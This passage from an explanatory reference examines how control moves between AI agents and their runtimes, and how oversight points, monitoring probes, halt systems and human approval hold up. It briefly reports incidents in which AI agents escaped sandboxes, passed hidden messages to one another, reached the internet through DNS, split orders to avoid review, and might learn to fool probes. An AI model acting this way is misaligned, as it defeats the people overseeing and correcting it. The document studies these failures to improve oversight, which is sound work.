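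*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) makes a similar division. One part proposes actions and predicts their consequences, a second regulates this planning, and a third carries out the immediate actions. The paper argues that adding a reasonably accurate world model to an existing policy need not make the policy worse, because the agent can follow the original policy unless the model's plan is better.

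Agents may fail to use a world model well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents access to one and found that they hesitated, over-analysed and misread its predictions. They had to keep track of imagined events alongside real ones. An ordering agent could confuse the two by simulating a delivery and then treating the vials as already on the shelf. A learned configurator might prevent such errors, but the parts that handle prediction and control would still need to communicate well within a single agent.

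### How training moves control into a language model

Developers can move some control into a language model without giving it a separate world model. In reinforcement learning on tool use, the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the choices made in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose a model attempts the same simulated month of ordering four times. In one attempt, it detects a missing delivery, orders from a second wholesaler and avoids a shortage, so it scores 1. The other three attempts end in shortages and score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below it. A method called GRPO uses these differences to make the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. Over many tasks, the model can learn when to try a second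 wholesaler without anyone writing a rule for it.

This training normally uses the information that tools return only as input for the next action. Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* describes recent work that also trains the agent to predict that information. A pharmacy agent would then learn from each of the wholesaler's replies as well as from the single score at the end of the month. Prediction and control would share one network, unlike in GIC.

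Guidance during training can help a model even after the guidance is removed. *PATS* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning while giving it written guidance. Without the guidance, the model assigned higher probability to successful solutions than a model that had never received any.

But if the support stays in the training examples, the model may learn to depend on it. *SkillCore* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on the same runs with or without "skills", which are reusable instructions that an agent can call up. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B tried to use a skill in 16.7% of test cases where none was available. This fell to 2.6% after training on runs with the skills removed, but rose to 44.5% after training on runs that kept them. A model with 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with rates of 0.9% after training without skills and 59.5%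 after training with them.

### Withdrawing a runtime in stages

Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, tested more directly whether a model can take over control functions from its runtime. Their agents answered questions about large collections of code, which they could search and read but not change. The researchers built four runtimes, each of which added one kind of support:

| Runtime | Added support | Job left to the model without it |
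|---|---|---|
| Tools only | Tools for searching and reading code | — |
| With state | Recent history, progress notes and detection of repeated actions | Track what it has found and avoid going in circles |
| With workflow | A sequence of stages: locate, read, connect, answer | Organise the investigation |
| Full | Checks on draft answers and up to two repair searches | Judge whether the evidence is sufficient |

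A model trained on successful runs can learn to follow this support without learning to replace it. If the runtime rejects a draft and the agent searches again, the model may learn only to search after a rejection. Harness Annealing therefore makes the judgement itself part of what the model has to produce. The training works in three steps:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, answers 464 training questions in all four runtimes, several times each. After filtering, 5,007 runs remain.
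2. Software divides each run into what the agent could see, a judgement about what to do next, and the action. The smaller model learns to produce the judgement and the action.
3. Training starts with runs from the full runtime, then adds runs without verification, then without the workflow, and finally with tools only. It mixes in some earlier examples and removes cues from others.

Training minimises −log π(judgement, action | information available), summed over the decisions. For a pharmacy agent, a judgement might be "the delivery record is missing, so stock may be lower than expected". The model would have to produce this itself, without the runtime flagging the missing record.

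Yang and colleagues tested the model after every stage in all four runtimes. GPT-5.5 scored its answers against reference answers, with a maximum of 100. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the 720 questions of the SWE-QA benchmark:

| Stage of training | Tools only | With state | With workflow | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.93 | 62.92 | 67.28 | 66.79 |
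| Full-runtime examples | 71.99 | 75.94 | 77.47 | 75.70 |
| Examples without verification added | 77.41 | 77.15 | 75.10 | 75.66 |
| Examples without workflow added | 77.00 | 76.62 | 76.43 | 76.45 |
| Tools-only examples added | 76.30 | 75.12 | 74.43 | 74.16 |

The main comparison is between the second and fourth rows. With tools alone, the score rose from 71.99 to 77.00 after annealing, above the 75.70 that the starting checkpoint scored with the full runtime. That checkpoint scored 77.47 when the runtime omitted the final checks, so the annealed model came within half a point of the best result with runtime support.

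The gap between the best and worst runtime also fell, from 5.48 points to 0.57. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can make an agent less sensitive to its runtime. It does not show how the agent would handle a disturbance in the outside world, such as a wholesaler that starts losing orders. In a separate test on 97 banking tasks, annealing seemed to help with an unfamiliar subject, but only modestly more than ordinary fine-tuning.

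The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, benefited less. Its tools-only score rose by 0.40 points on SWE-QA and 1.36 on a related benchmark, SWE-QA-Pro, while its sensitivity to the runtime increased slightly on SWE-QA. Before training, it had already scored higher on SWE-QA with tools alone than with the full runtime, so the runtime provided little support for training to replace. The final stage of training lowered the smaller model's SWE-QA scores in every runtime, which shows that adding more examples with less support does not always help.

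Plain fine-tuning on complete runs had a much worse effect. The 9B model's tools-only score fell from 59.93 to between 16.51 and 32.45, depending on which runtime had produced the examples. The same fine-tuned models scored between 58 and 66 in the other three runtimes, so a developer who always tested with extra support could have missed the drop. Training on tools-only runs did not prevent it, so a mismatch between training and testing cannot be the whole explanation. The two training methods also differed in how much text they trained on and how many updates they made.

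To measure the change in control itself, Yang and colleagues replayed 395 decisions with the runtime's cues removed from the model's input. The model's score for choosing correctly between stopping and continuing rose from 64.43 after the first stage to 87.79 after the last. Its score for naming the next tool barely changed because it was already above 96%. The test supplied the recorded reasoning before each decision, so it shows that the model could act on that reasoning without the cues, but doesn't show that it could have produced the reasoning.

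It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from withdrawing support in stages. A 9B model trained only on tools-only examples, with the same explicit judgements, nearly matched the annealed model on SWE-QA-Pro (77.52 against 77.73) but scored lower on SWE-QA (72.48 against 77.00). The annealed model had also received more training, and the experiment used one random seed and two models from the same family. The results show that a model can take over some of a runtime's guidance, but not that this order of training is responsible.

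All four runtimes kept the tools, the limits on how the agent could use them, and a token budget outside the model. The experiment moved decisions about investigating, checking and stopping into the model, but did not test whether a model could safely set its own permissions.

### When the runtime does more than the model can absorb

A runtime can also supply computation that a model of the same size cannot reproduce. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, illustrate this with finding a path through a network. Suppose hospitals lend medicines to one another, and a pharmacist wants to know whether vials from one hospital could reach another through a chain of loans. The model only has to answer whether one hospital lends directly to another. The runtime does the rest:

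1. It asks which hospitals the first one lends to and puts them on a list.
2. It takes a hospital from the list, asks where that one lends, and adds any hospitals it has not yet checked.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the destination or the list is empty.

If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size cannot solve every such problem in a single pass, even with a chain of reasoning whose length grows logarithmically with the problem's size. The runtime can solve them because it keeps a list and calls the model as often as necessary.

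The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics. A runtime that made 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B, combining proposed solutions in a tree, answered 43.6% of problems correctly. The same model, trained to reproduce this process in one continuous response, levelled off at about 36%. A trained model with 4 billion parameters matched the runtime's accuracy. In smaller experiments, the trained model also caught up when the runtime was simpler or the chain of reasoning was longer, at least on familiar kinds of problem.

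These findings are compatible with those of Harness Annealing, where agents still made a series of tool calls and had to learn fairly simple guidance rather than a large search. Together, the two studies suggest that moving control into the model works better when the model has enough capacity and enough steps for the task. A developer who removes code from the runtime may therefore have to pay for a larger model or more reasoning.

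### Learned control that stays outside

A runtime can also learn. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) leaves a language model unchanged and trains a separate controller to direct it. At each step, the controller chooses one of seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The language model still produces the content. In a pharmacy, the controller might choose "check" after the model drafts an order, and the runtime would then compare the order with the latest stock count.

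The controller learns from recorded attempts, giving more weight to those that did better than others on the same task. The weight is

w = exp((score − average score for the task) / β)

where β controls how strongly training favours the better attempts. If three attempts score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.3, their weights are about 2.7, 1 and 0.4. The controller learns to imitate the best attempt about seven times as strongly as the worst. It cannot discover a strategy that is missing from the recordings.

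Across eight settings, the largest gains were 18.2 percentage points on retail customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. In the other five, scores changed by −1.3 to +2.6 points. Each setting had only 20 test tasks, although the researchers ran them repeatedly. The coding gain depended on a revised scoring method that gave credit for testing and checking as well as the result.

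Yi and Song emphasise that the controller learned to check work before submitting it. In the retail tasks, however, it did so in only 17.2% of attempts. Even if every check had turned a score of zero into full marks, checking would have added 17.2 points, less than the total gain. Forcing a check every time also added almost nothing. Other changes in the controller's behaviour must therefore have contributed.

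HarnessMDP shows that whether control is learned and whether it sits inside the model are separate choices. Its controller learns to make decisions through training, as an integrated agent does, but it is a separate program that can record each decision. An auditor could see that the controller chose "submit" without checking, although the reason would still be hidden in learned weights.

### Whether control is moving inward

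Weinreb and Sainburg predict that control will keep moving into the model. They add that companies may sell a model and its runtime as one product, which would hide the boundary between them without removing it.

A history of coding agents by Latent Space, an AI publication, supports part of this account. Latent Space describes an early version of the coding agent Devin as a premature attempt to give the model autonomy, with a success rate of about 15% in one outside test. It argues that by the end of 2024 models had become capable enough that their runtimes were limiting them, and that Anthropic built Claude Code to take advantage of this. Liu and Han found that a very simple runtime performs about as well on average as Claude Code, which we would also expect if recent models had taken over much of the runtime's work.

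Yet runtimes remain large. TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) reports that a packaging error in March 2026 exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues' study of 35 releases, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), found that token use in one runtime, Qwen Code, nearly doubled without a significant gain in its score. Its initial instructions and tool descriptions grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns.

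These figures are weak evidence that control has moved back from models to runtimes. The Claude Code figure describes a single date. In Qwen Code, one of the largest changes added support for other languages, and another changed the format of its input and output. Neither necessarily gives the runtime more control over what the agent does next. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used the same model throughout their experiment, so their results cannot show how a runtime's role changes as models improve.

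Others expect the runtime to matter more as models become more capable. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* argues that the main difficulty is shifting from the model's reasoning to the runtime's ability to carry out the model's intended actions and report the results. Such a runtime could grow more complex while making fewer decisions. In a related case from ARC-AGI-3, the software outside the model grew because GPT-6 Astra chose to write route-finding programs.

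*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more direct objection, arguing that larger models propose better next steps but are not reliably better able to monitor, check and revise a long piece of work. Much of the survey's evidence comes from earlier models, and Harness Annealing suggests that suitable training can supply some of these abilities. Harness Annealing also supports the survey's point that the abilities do not appear automatically, since ordinary training on successful runs made the 9B model perform far worse without its runtime.

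Removing one control function at a time, as Yang and colleagues did, shows whether the agent still does that job without it. This is a better test than counting lines of code, which cannot settle the dispute. The evidence so far suggests that models are taking over more of the decisions about how to investigate, when to retry and when to stop. Production systems such as Managed Agents still keep memory, credentials and tool execution outside the model. Better models may make a rule about searching for a second wholesaler unnecessary, but a hospital will still have a reason to limit how much any one system can spend.

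## Oversight points and how many each design leaves

An oversight point is a place outside the model where a person or a separate program can observe, change or block something that determines what the system does. A spending limit on the pharmacy's ordering agent is one example. The person or program can also observe something inside the model. If a model has learned to ask the pharmacist about large orders, the screen where the pharmacist answers is an oversight point, but the model's habit of asking is not.

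People can use oversight points in four ways. They can see what an agent is doing through logs, stated plans and records of tool calls. They can edit its goal, stored memory or list of tools. They can block a single action by withholding a permission, refusing approval or setting a spending limit, and they can stop the whole run. One point can have several uses. The pharmacist's approval screen, for instance, shows an order and lets the pharmacist edit or refuse it.

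### Four tests of an oversight point

The protection that a point gives depends on four questions:

1. Does it show or touch something that decides the agent's behaviour? An order waiting to go to the wholesaler passes this test. A written plan passes only if the agent's orders follow from it, which is not always the case.
2. Does it come in time? The wholesaler's monthly invoice lists every order, but by then the vials have arrived.
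3. Does it work without the model's cooperation? Code that rejects orders above €5,000 does, but a sentence in the prompt does not.
4. Would it fail together with other points? If one program keeps the log and enforces the spending limit, a crash disables both.

An oversight point that fails a test can still be useful. The invoice comes too late to prevent a bad order, but it may reveal a pattern that leads the hospital to lower the limit.

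The fourth test matters most when a designer adds a second safeguard to make up for weaknesses in the first. Suppose two checks each miss one bad order in ten. If their misses are independent, one bad order in a hundred gets past both. But if both checks compare the order with the same stock count, and errors in that count cause all their misses, one in ten gets past both, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

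OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were not supposed to have contact with one another or the internet. Both barriers failed at an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents left files there as messages for one another and used the service to reach the internet. The model compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

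### Counting the points in the pharmacy

The table below is this reference's own analysis of the three pharmacy designs. "See" means that someone outside the model can read how the system is performing a function while it runs, and "change" means that someone can alter how the system performs it without retraining. "Block" means refusing a single step, and "stop" means ending the whole run. The count treats choosing the steps that lead up to an order, such as comparing two wholesalers' quotes, separately from choosing the order itself.

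The analysis assumes that the hospital can see the Cartesian agent's tool calls and stored memory through the agent's runtime. It also assumes that the integrated agent learned its goal in training and sends its orders through a gateway program that the hospital controls.

| Control function | Bounded service | Cartesian agent | Integrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | See, change | See, change | None |
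| Granting permissions | See, change | See, change | See, change |
| Choosing the steps before an order | See, change, block | See, change, block | None |
| Choosing the order itself | See, change, block | See, change, block | See, change, block |
| Keeping memory | See, change | See, change | None |
| Checking results | See, change | See, change | None |
| Retrying and recovering | See, change | See, change | None |
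| Stopping | See, change, stop | See, change, stop | Stop |
| Total | 19 | 19 | 6 |

Integration removes 13 oversight points, 12 of which let people see or change something. Suppose the agent keeps ordering from a slow supplier because it has wrongly recorded that the supplier delivers in two days. In the Cartesian design, the pharmacist can find that record in the stored memory and correct it. In the integrated design, the pharmacist sees only the resulting orders and can refuse them one by one until the developer retrains the network.

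The remaining oversight points are at the edge of the system and don't depend on how the agent reaches its decisions. The hospital can still hold an order at the gateway, withdraw the agent's login to the wholesaler, restrict its network connection to a single address or cut the power to its computers.

The bounded service and the Cartesian agent have the same number of oversight points, but the Cartesian agent can place orders while nobody is paying attention, unless its runtime requires approval. The Cartesian column covers only the part of each function that the runtime performs or displays, so it leaves out the model's internal process for choosing between two wholesalers, which is as hard to inspect as the integrated agent's.

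The exact totals depend on how the table divides the functions. Splitting memory into order history and supplier notes would add two points to the Cartesian agent and none to the integrated one. Real systems can also combine features of both designs. For example, Alibaba's replenishment network has learned to make the ordering decision, but staff can still see and correct the stock record it receives.

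### A robot with an off switch

A physical machine is a useful test of the definition because it can be highly integrated and still have an obvious external control. Suppose the pharmacy buys a robot that puts vials on shelves. A single learned network turns camera images into movements, keeps its own memory and decides when the job is done. A switch on the wall cuts the power to the motors.

The switch is a strong oversight point. It controls the power the robot needs to move, and it works whatever the network outputs because its circuit bypasses the network. A button that only sent the network a request to stop would fail the third test. The switch still depends on someone being near enough to use it in time. Cutting the power may also make the arm drop a tray it is holding, so the designers might add brakes that lock the arm in place.

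However, the switch only helps if someone notices a problem. If the robot puts vials of the wrong strength on a shelf, its movements look normal, so nobody has a reason to press the switch. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Training could make the problem worse. If the developer scored every interrupted shift as a failure, the network might learn to avoid whatever makes people use the switch, for example by having the robot work where staff can't see it.

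### How far the external choke points shrink

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that integration leaves outsiders fewer control variables to see and that external choke points shrink. The pharmacy count supports the first prediction, though almost by definition. It supports the second only in part, because the hospital can no longer block intermediate steps but can still block orders and halt the system. Weinreb and Sainburg expect limits on actuation to remain valuable but argue that such limits cannot replace a model that has learned the right goals.

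More mistakes also have to be caught at the remaining points. In the Cartesian design, a pharmacist or a checking program might notice that the agent has looked up the wrong product code two steps before it orders anything. In the integrated design, the mistake could first show up at the gateway, where an order for the wrong medicine can look ordinary. Counting choke points therefore understates the loss of oversight, because people need to see what is happening to know when to block or stop it.

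Oversight also depends on who has access to each point. If a supplier sells the model and runtime as one product, the runtime may contain a readable memory that only the supplier can open. Although the agent would be Cartesian, the hospital would have little more oversight of it than of an integrated one.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can no longer act alone once its agents deal with those of other organisations. If the wholesaler uses an agent to process orders and choose substitute medicines, the hospital can stop its own agent but not the wholesaler's. The hospital would need a contract that gives it a log of substitutions or the right to refuse them.

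### Reading the network's internal states

Developers could recover some of the lost visibility by reading what happens inside the network. As a network works, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. In its simplest form, it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To build one for the pharmacy, the developer would record activations from simulated months in which the agent split orders to avoid the spending limit and from months in which it did not. The developer would then choose w and b so that the score separates the two, and set a threshold for raising an alarm.

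OpenAI already uses probes on its language models. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token it produces. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

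A probe needs further layers behind it because most of its alarms may be false when attempts to get around the limit are rare. Suppose one order in 1,000 is such an attempt, and the probe catches 90% of these attempts but also flags 1% of honest orders. In 100,000 orders, it would catch 90 of the 100 attempts and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. A pharmacist who had to investigate every alarm might soon stop taking them seriously.

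A probe does not rely on the model to report its own behaviour, and it can work quickly enough to hold an order. But it detects a pattern that accompanied the behaviour in the developer's examples, so it might miss an agent that reached the same result in a different way. If the developer trained the network to avoid alarms, training could reward activations that the probe fails to recognise instead of better behaviour. Probes also restore only the ability to inspect the agent. Correcting its mistaken belief about the slow supplier would require a reliable way to edit the network's memory, which is harder than detecting a pattern in it.

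### Testing how an agent stops and recovers

Weinreb and Sainburg argue that evaluations become more important as control moves inward, especially evaluations of safe recovery, learned stopping rules and corrigibility (whether the system accepts correction). At the pharmacy, a tester could make some simulated deliveries go missing and check whether the agent recovers without ordering far too much. The tester could also tell the agent to stop when it is halfway through a purchase, or make the task impossible and see whether the agent hands it back to the pharmacist.

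Passing such tests puts an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to fail, but the limit can be loose. If an agent has a probability p of ignoring an instruction to stop, the chance that it obeys n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. An agent that stops in all 300 trials could still fail in about 1% of cases, and showing that it fails in fewer than one case in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. These figures assume that the trials resemble the situations the agent will face in use.

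OpenAI runs behavioural tests on a new model before its employees can use it outside the research sandbox. According to 日本時事新聞, some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of work done with Codex to measure how the new model tends to behave. These tests can help people decide whether to deploy an agent and which of its actions should need approval, but they are not oversight points because they don't let anyone intervene in a running agent.

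### Checkpoints, escalation and drafts

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes two ways of bringing in a person when agents handle regulated work. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step every time, whatever the agent has produced. Escalation is a pause the agent starts when it judges that it should not continue alone. At the pharmacy, a checkpoint would send every antibiotic order to the pharmacist, while escalation would send only the orders the agent was unsure about.

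A checkpoint enforced by the runtime passes the third test, but escalation that relies on the model's own judgement does not. One of Safin and Balta's examples shows why an organisation might still prefer escalation. A public body used agents to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. The system's designers considered having an expert approve every email but dropped this checkpoint as the classifier became more accurate. The system instead sends a document to an expert when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

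Suppose the classifier gets 20 of 1,000 documents wrong and is unsure about 60, including 15 of the ones it gets wrong. With a checkpoint, an expert would see all 20 errors but have to review all 1,000 documents. With escalation, the expert would review only the 60 unsure cases, and the five errors the classifier was confident about would go out unreviewed. If the classifier is separate from the language model, escalation depends less on how the language model behaves, but it still fails when the classifier is wrongly confident.

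Safin and Balta also describe two ways to limit what an agent can do. "Tool fencing" builds a restriction, such as the €5,000 limit, into the tool itself. "Write staging" saves an action as a draft that takes effect only after a separate step. If the pharmacy's gateway held orders as drafts until 5 p.m., a pharmacist who spotted a problem at noon could still withdraw the morning's orders. Staging therefore gives slower oversight points time to work. Safin and Balta give design examples of these tactics but leave measuring how well they work to future research.

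Checks on single actions can also miss what an agent does over a whole task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models would stop and return to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. In the pharmacy, such monitoring could detect that the agent had split a large order in two to avoid the pharmacist's review.

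### A central halt at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every job on the company's research infrastructure in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

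The halt operates in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers did not build a stop function into their own programs. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the infrastructure temporarily stores the result of checking whether a job is allowed to run. OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research jobs also stops.

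Stopping by default is sensible for research, where an interruption mostly wastes time and money. A hospital that copied the design would stop ordering antibiotics whenever its halt system failed, so it would need a fallback, such as a pharmacist who takes over or a simple base-stock rule. Halting a model's output also does not undo its earlier actions, so orders the wholesaler had already accepted would still arrive unless someone cancelled them.

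The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a training task at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster halt could have shortened only the part of that delay after the decision to stop.

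OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the wait for a human decision, though a false alarm will interrupt legitimate work. The company also added blocks to two independent layers after the September incident, so that a fault in one layer alone would not let a model out.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system and its risks, overseers must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

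These duties include seeing, blocking and stopping, but they do not specify where control functions must be. An integrated robot could meet the stop-button requirement with a well-designed switch. Its provider would probably find it harder to show that staff can interpret the robot's behaviour and notice problems in time, because the evidence they need may exist only inside the network.

Article 14 does not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the human oversight duty moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment screening and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. An agent that only orders stock for a pharmacy would probably fall outside both groups, so the hospital would have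 to ask for oversight points in its contract with the supplier.

### What developers disclose about their agents

A hospital comparing products would find patchy information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public documents about 30 widely used agents, with a cutoff at the end of 2025, and asked the developers for corrections.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
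|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without detailed records of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |

The researchers did not test the agents, and only four developers gave substantive comments, so a missing entry may mean that a control exists but the developer has not described it. The figures therefore reflect the information available to buyers more than the products' actual capabilities.

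Approval rules also varied between products. Command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while some browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as payments. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. Breeze is also one of the four products with no documented way to stop a running agent.

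A documented stop can also halt more than staff want it to. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms let customers stop all their agents or withdraw a deployment, but not stop a single run. A hospital that uses one agent to order antibiotics and another to order anaesthetics might then have to shut down both to deal with a fault in one, which would give staff a reason to hesitate.

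## Whether oversight points give people effective control

Each oversight point gives people a chance to intervene. How well they use it depends on how much attention they can spare and whether the information they see reflects what is driving the agent's behavior. Similarly, a pharmacist who can refuse any order may still approve a bad one because it arrives among hundreds of good ones or because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

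### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed public data on how closely people supervise AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the start of 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' supervision changed as they gained experience.

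| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many dangerous actions users catch. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

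Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A Claude model made these classifications without access to any later review by customers.

The agent made up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful but, like any escalation, they depend on the model detecting when it should ask.

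### An experiment on permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that they engage more with plans than with single commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

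To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate model, the classifier, checks actions and blocks risky ones. These are the combined results:

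| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised this only to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, so the two checks missed more of the same commands than chance would predict.

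The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who clicked through prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. The company published the study in support of making auto mode the default. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% is large, and even the early rate is low for commands chosen to look dangerous.

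An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but it does make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged the user as having consented to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

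### When extra checkpoints reduce the number caught

Suppose the hospital sends *n* orders a week to one pharmacist for approval. If *b(n)* of them are bad and the pharmacist catches a fraction *c(n)* of the bad ones, then

bad orders caught = b(n) × c(n)

Adding checkpoints raises *b*, because more of the bad orders reach the pharmacist, but it lowers *c* if the pharmacist has less attention for each request. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

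| Orders that need approval | Requests a week | Bad orders among them | Share caught | Bad orders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest only | 20 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Large and medium | 100 | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| All | 400 | 5 | 15% | 0.75 |

A pharmacist who reviews all 400 orders catches less than a third as many bad ones as a pharmacist who reviews only the largest 20. Reviewing all 400 would be worthwhile only if the pharmacist still caught more than 48% of the bad orders, since 0.48 × 5 = 2.4.

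The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The share caught depends only on the number of requests, and falls as that number rises.
- The hospital can tell in advance which orders are more likely to be bad.
- Every bad order does the same harm, and nothing else stops the ones the pharmacist misses.
- The agent proposes the same orders however many the pharmacist reviews.

If the extra requests went to a second pharmacist who had time to spare, the share caught would not necessarily fall. The first assumption also doesn't apply to an automatic check, and auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer.

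Suppose each of 100 sessions contains one dangerous command. Anthropic's figures suggest that reviewers would catch roughly 17 of these commands if they appeared early in the session, but about 5 if the designer added routine prompts so that more than 50 came before each one. The added prompts contain no danger for reviewers to catch, so they only use up attention. This estimate assumes that the earlier prompts caused the decline.

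Too many prompts can also lead people to turn off permission checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Counting the prompts in the default settings would therefore overstate how many prompts users see.

People don't have to respond to logs immediately, but a person or a program still has to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 141,000 records that found three cases of unauthorised access but missed a set of records containing a fourth. The hospital could similarly have a complete log of its agent's actions and still overlook an important entry.

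### The argument that readable plans make agents safer

Attention is more useful when the agent's plans are easy to understand. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made this part of a case for language agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent, in their sense, is a language model inside a program that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their argument about readability runs roughly as follows:

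1. The agent records what it believes, what it wants and what it plans to do in ordinary language.
2. The program feeds these sentences back to the model, so they help determine what the agent does next.
3. People can read the sentences and so understand why the agent acts, much as they understand one another without examining neurons.
4. They can therefore notice a dangerous plan and change it before the agent carries it out.

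Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that people can give such an agent its goal in a sentence, without designing a reward that might capture the wrong thing. In the pharmacy, the goal might be "keep enough antibiotics for two weeks". Readable beliefs would also let the pharmacist correct the agent's mistaken record of a slow supplier's delivery time.

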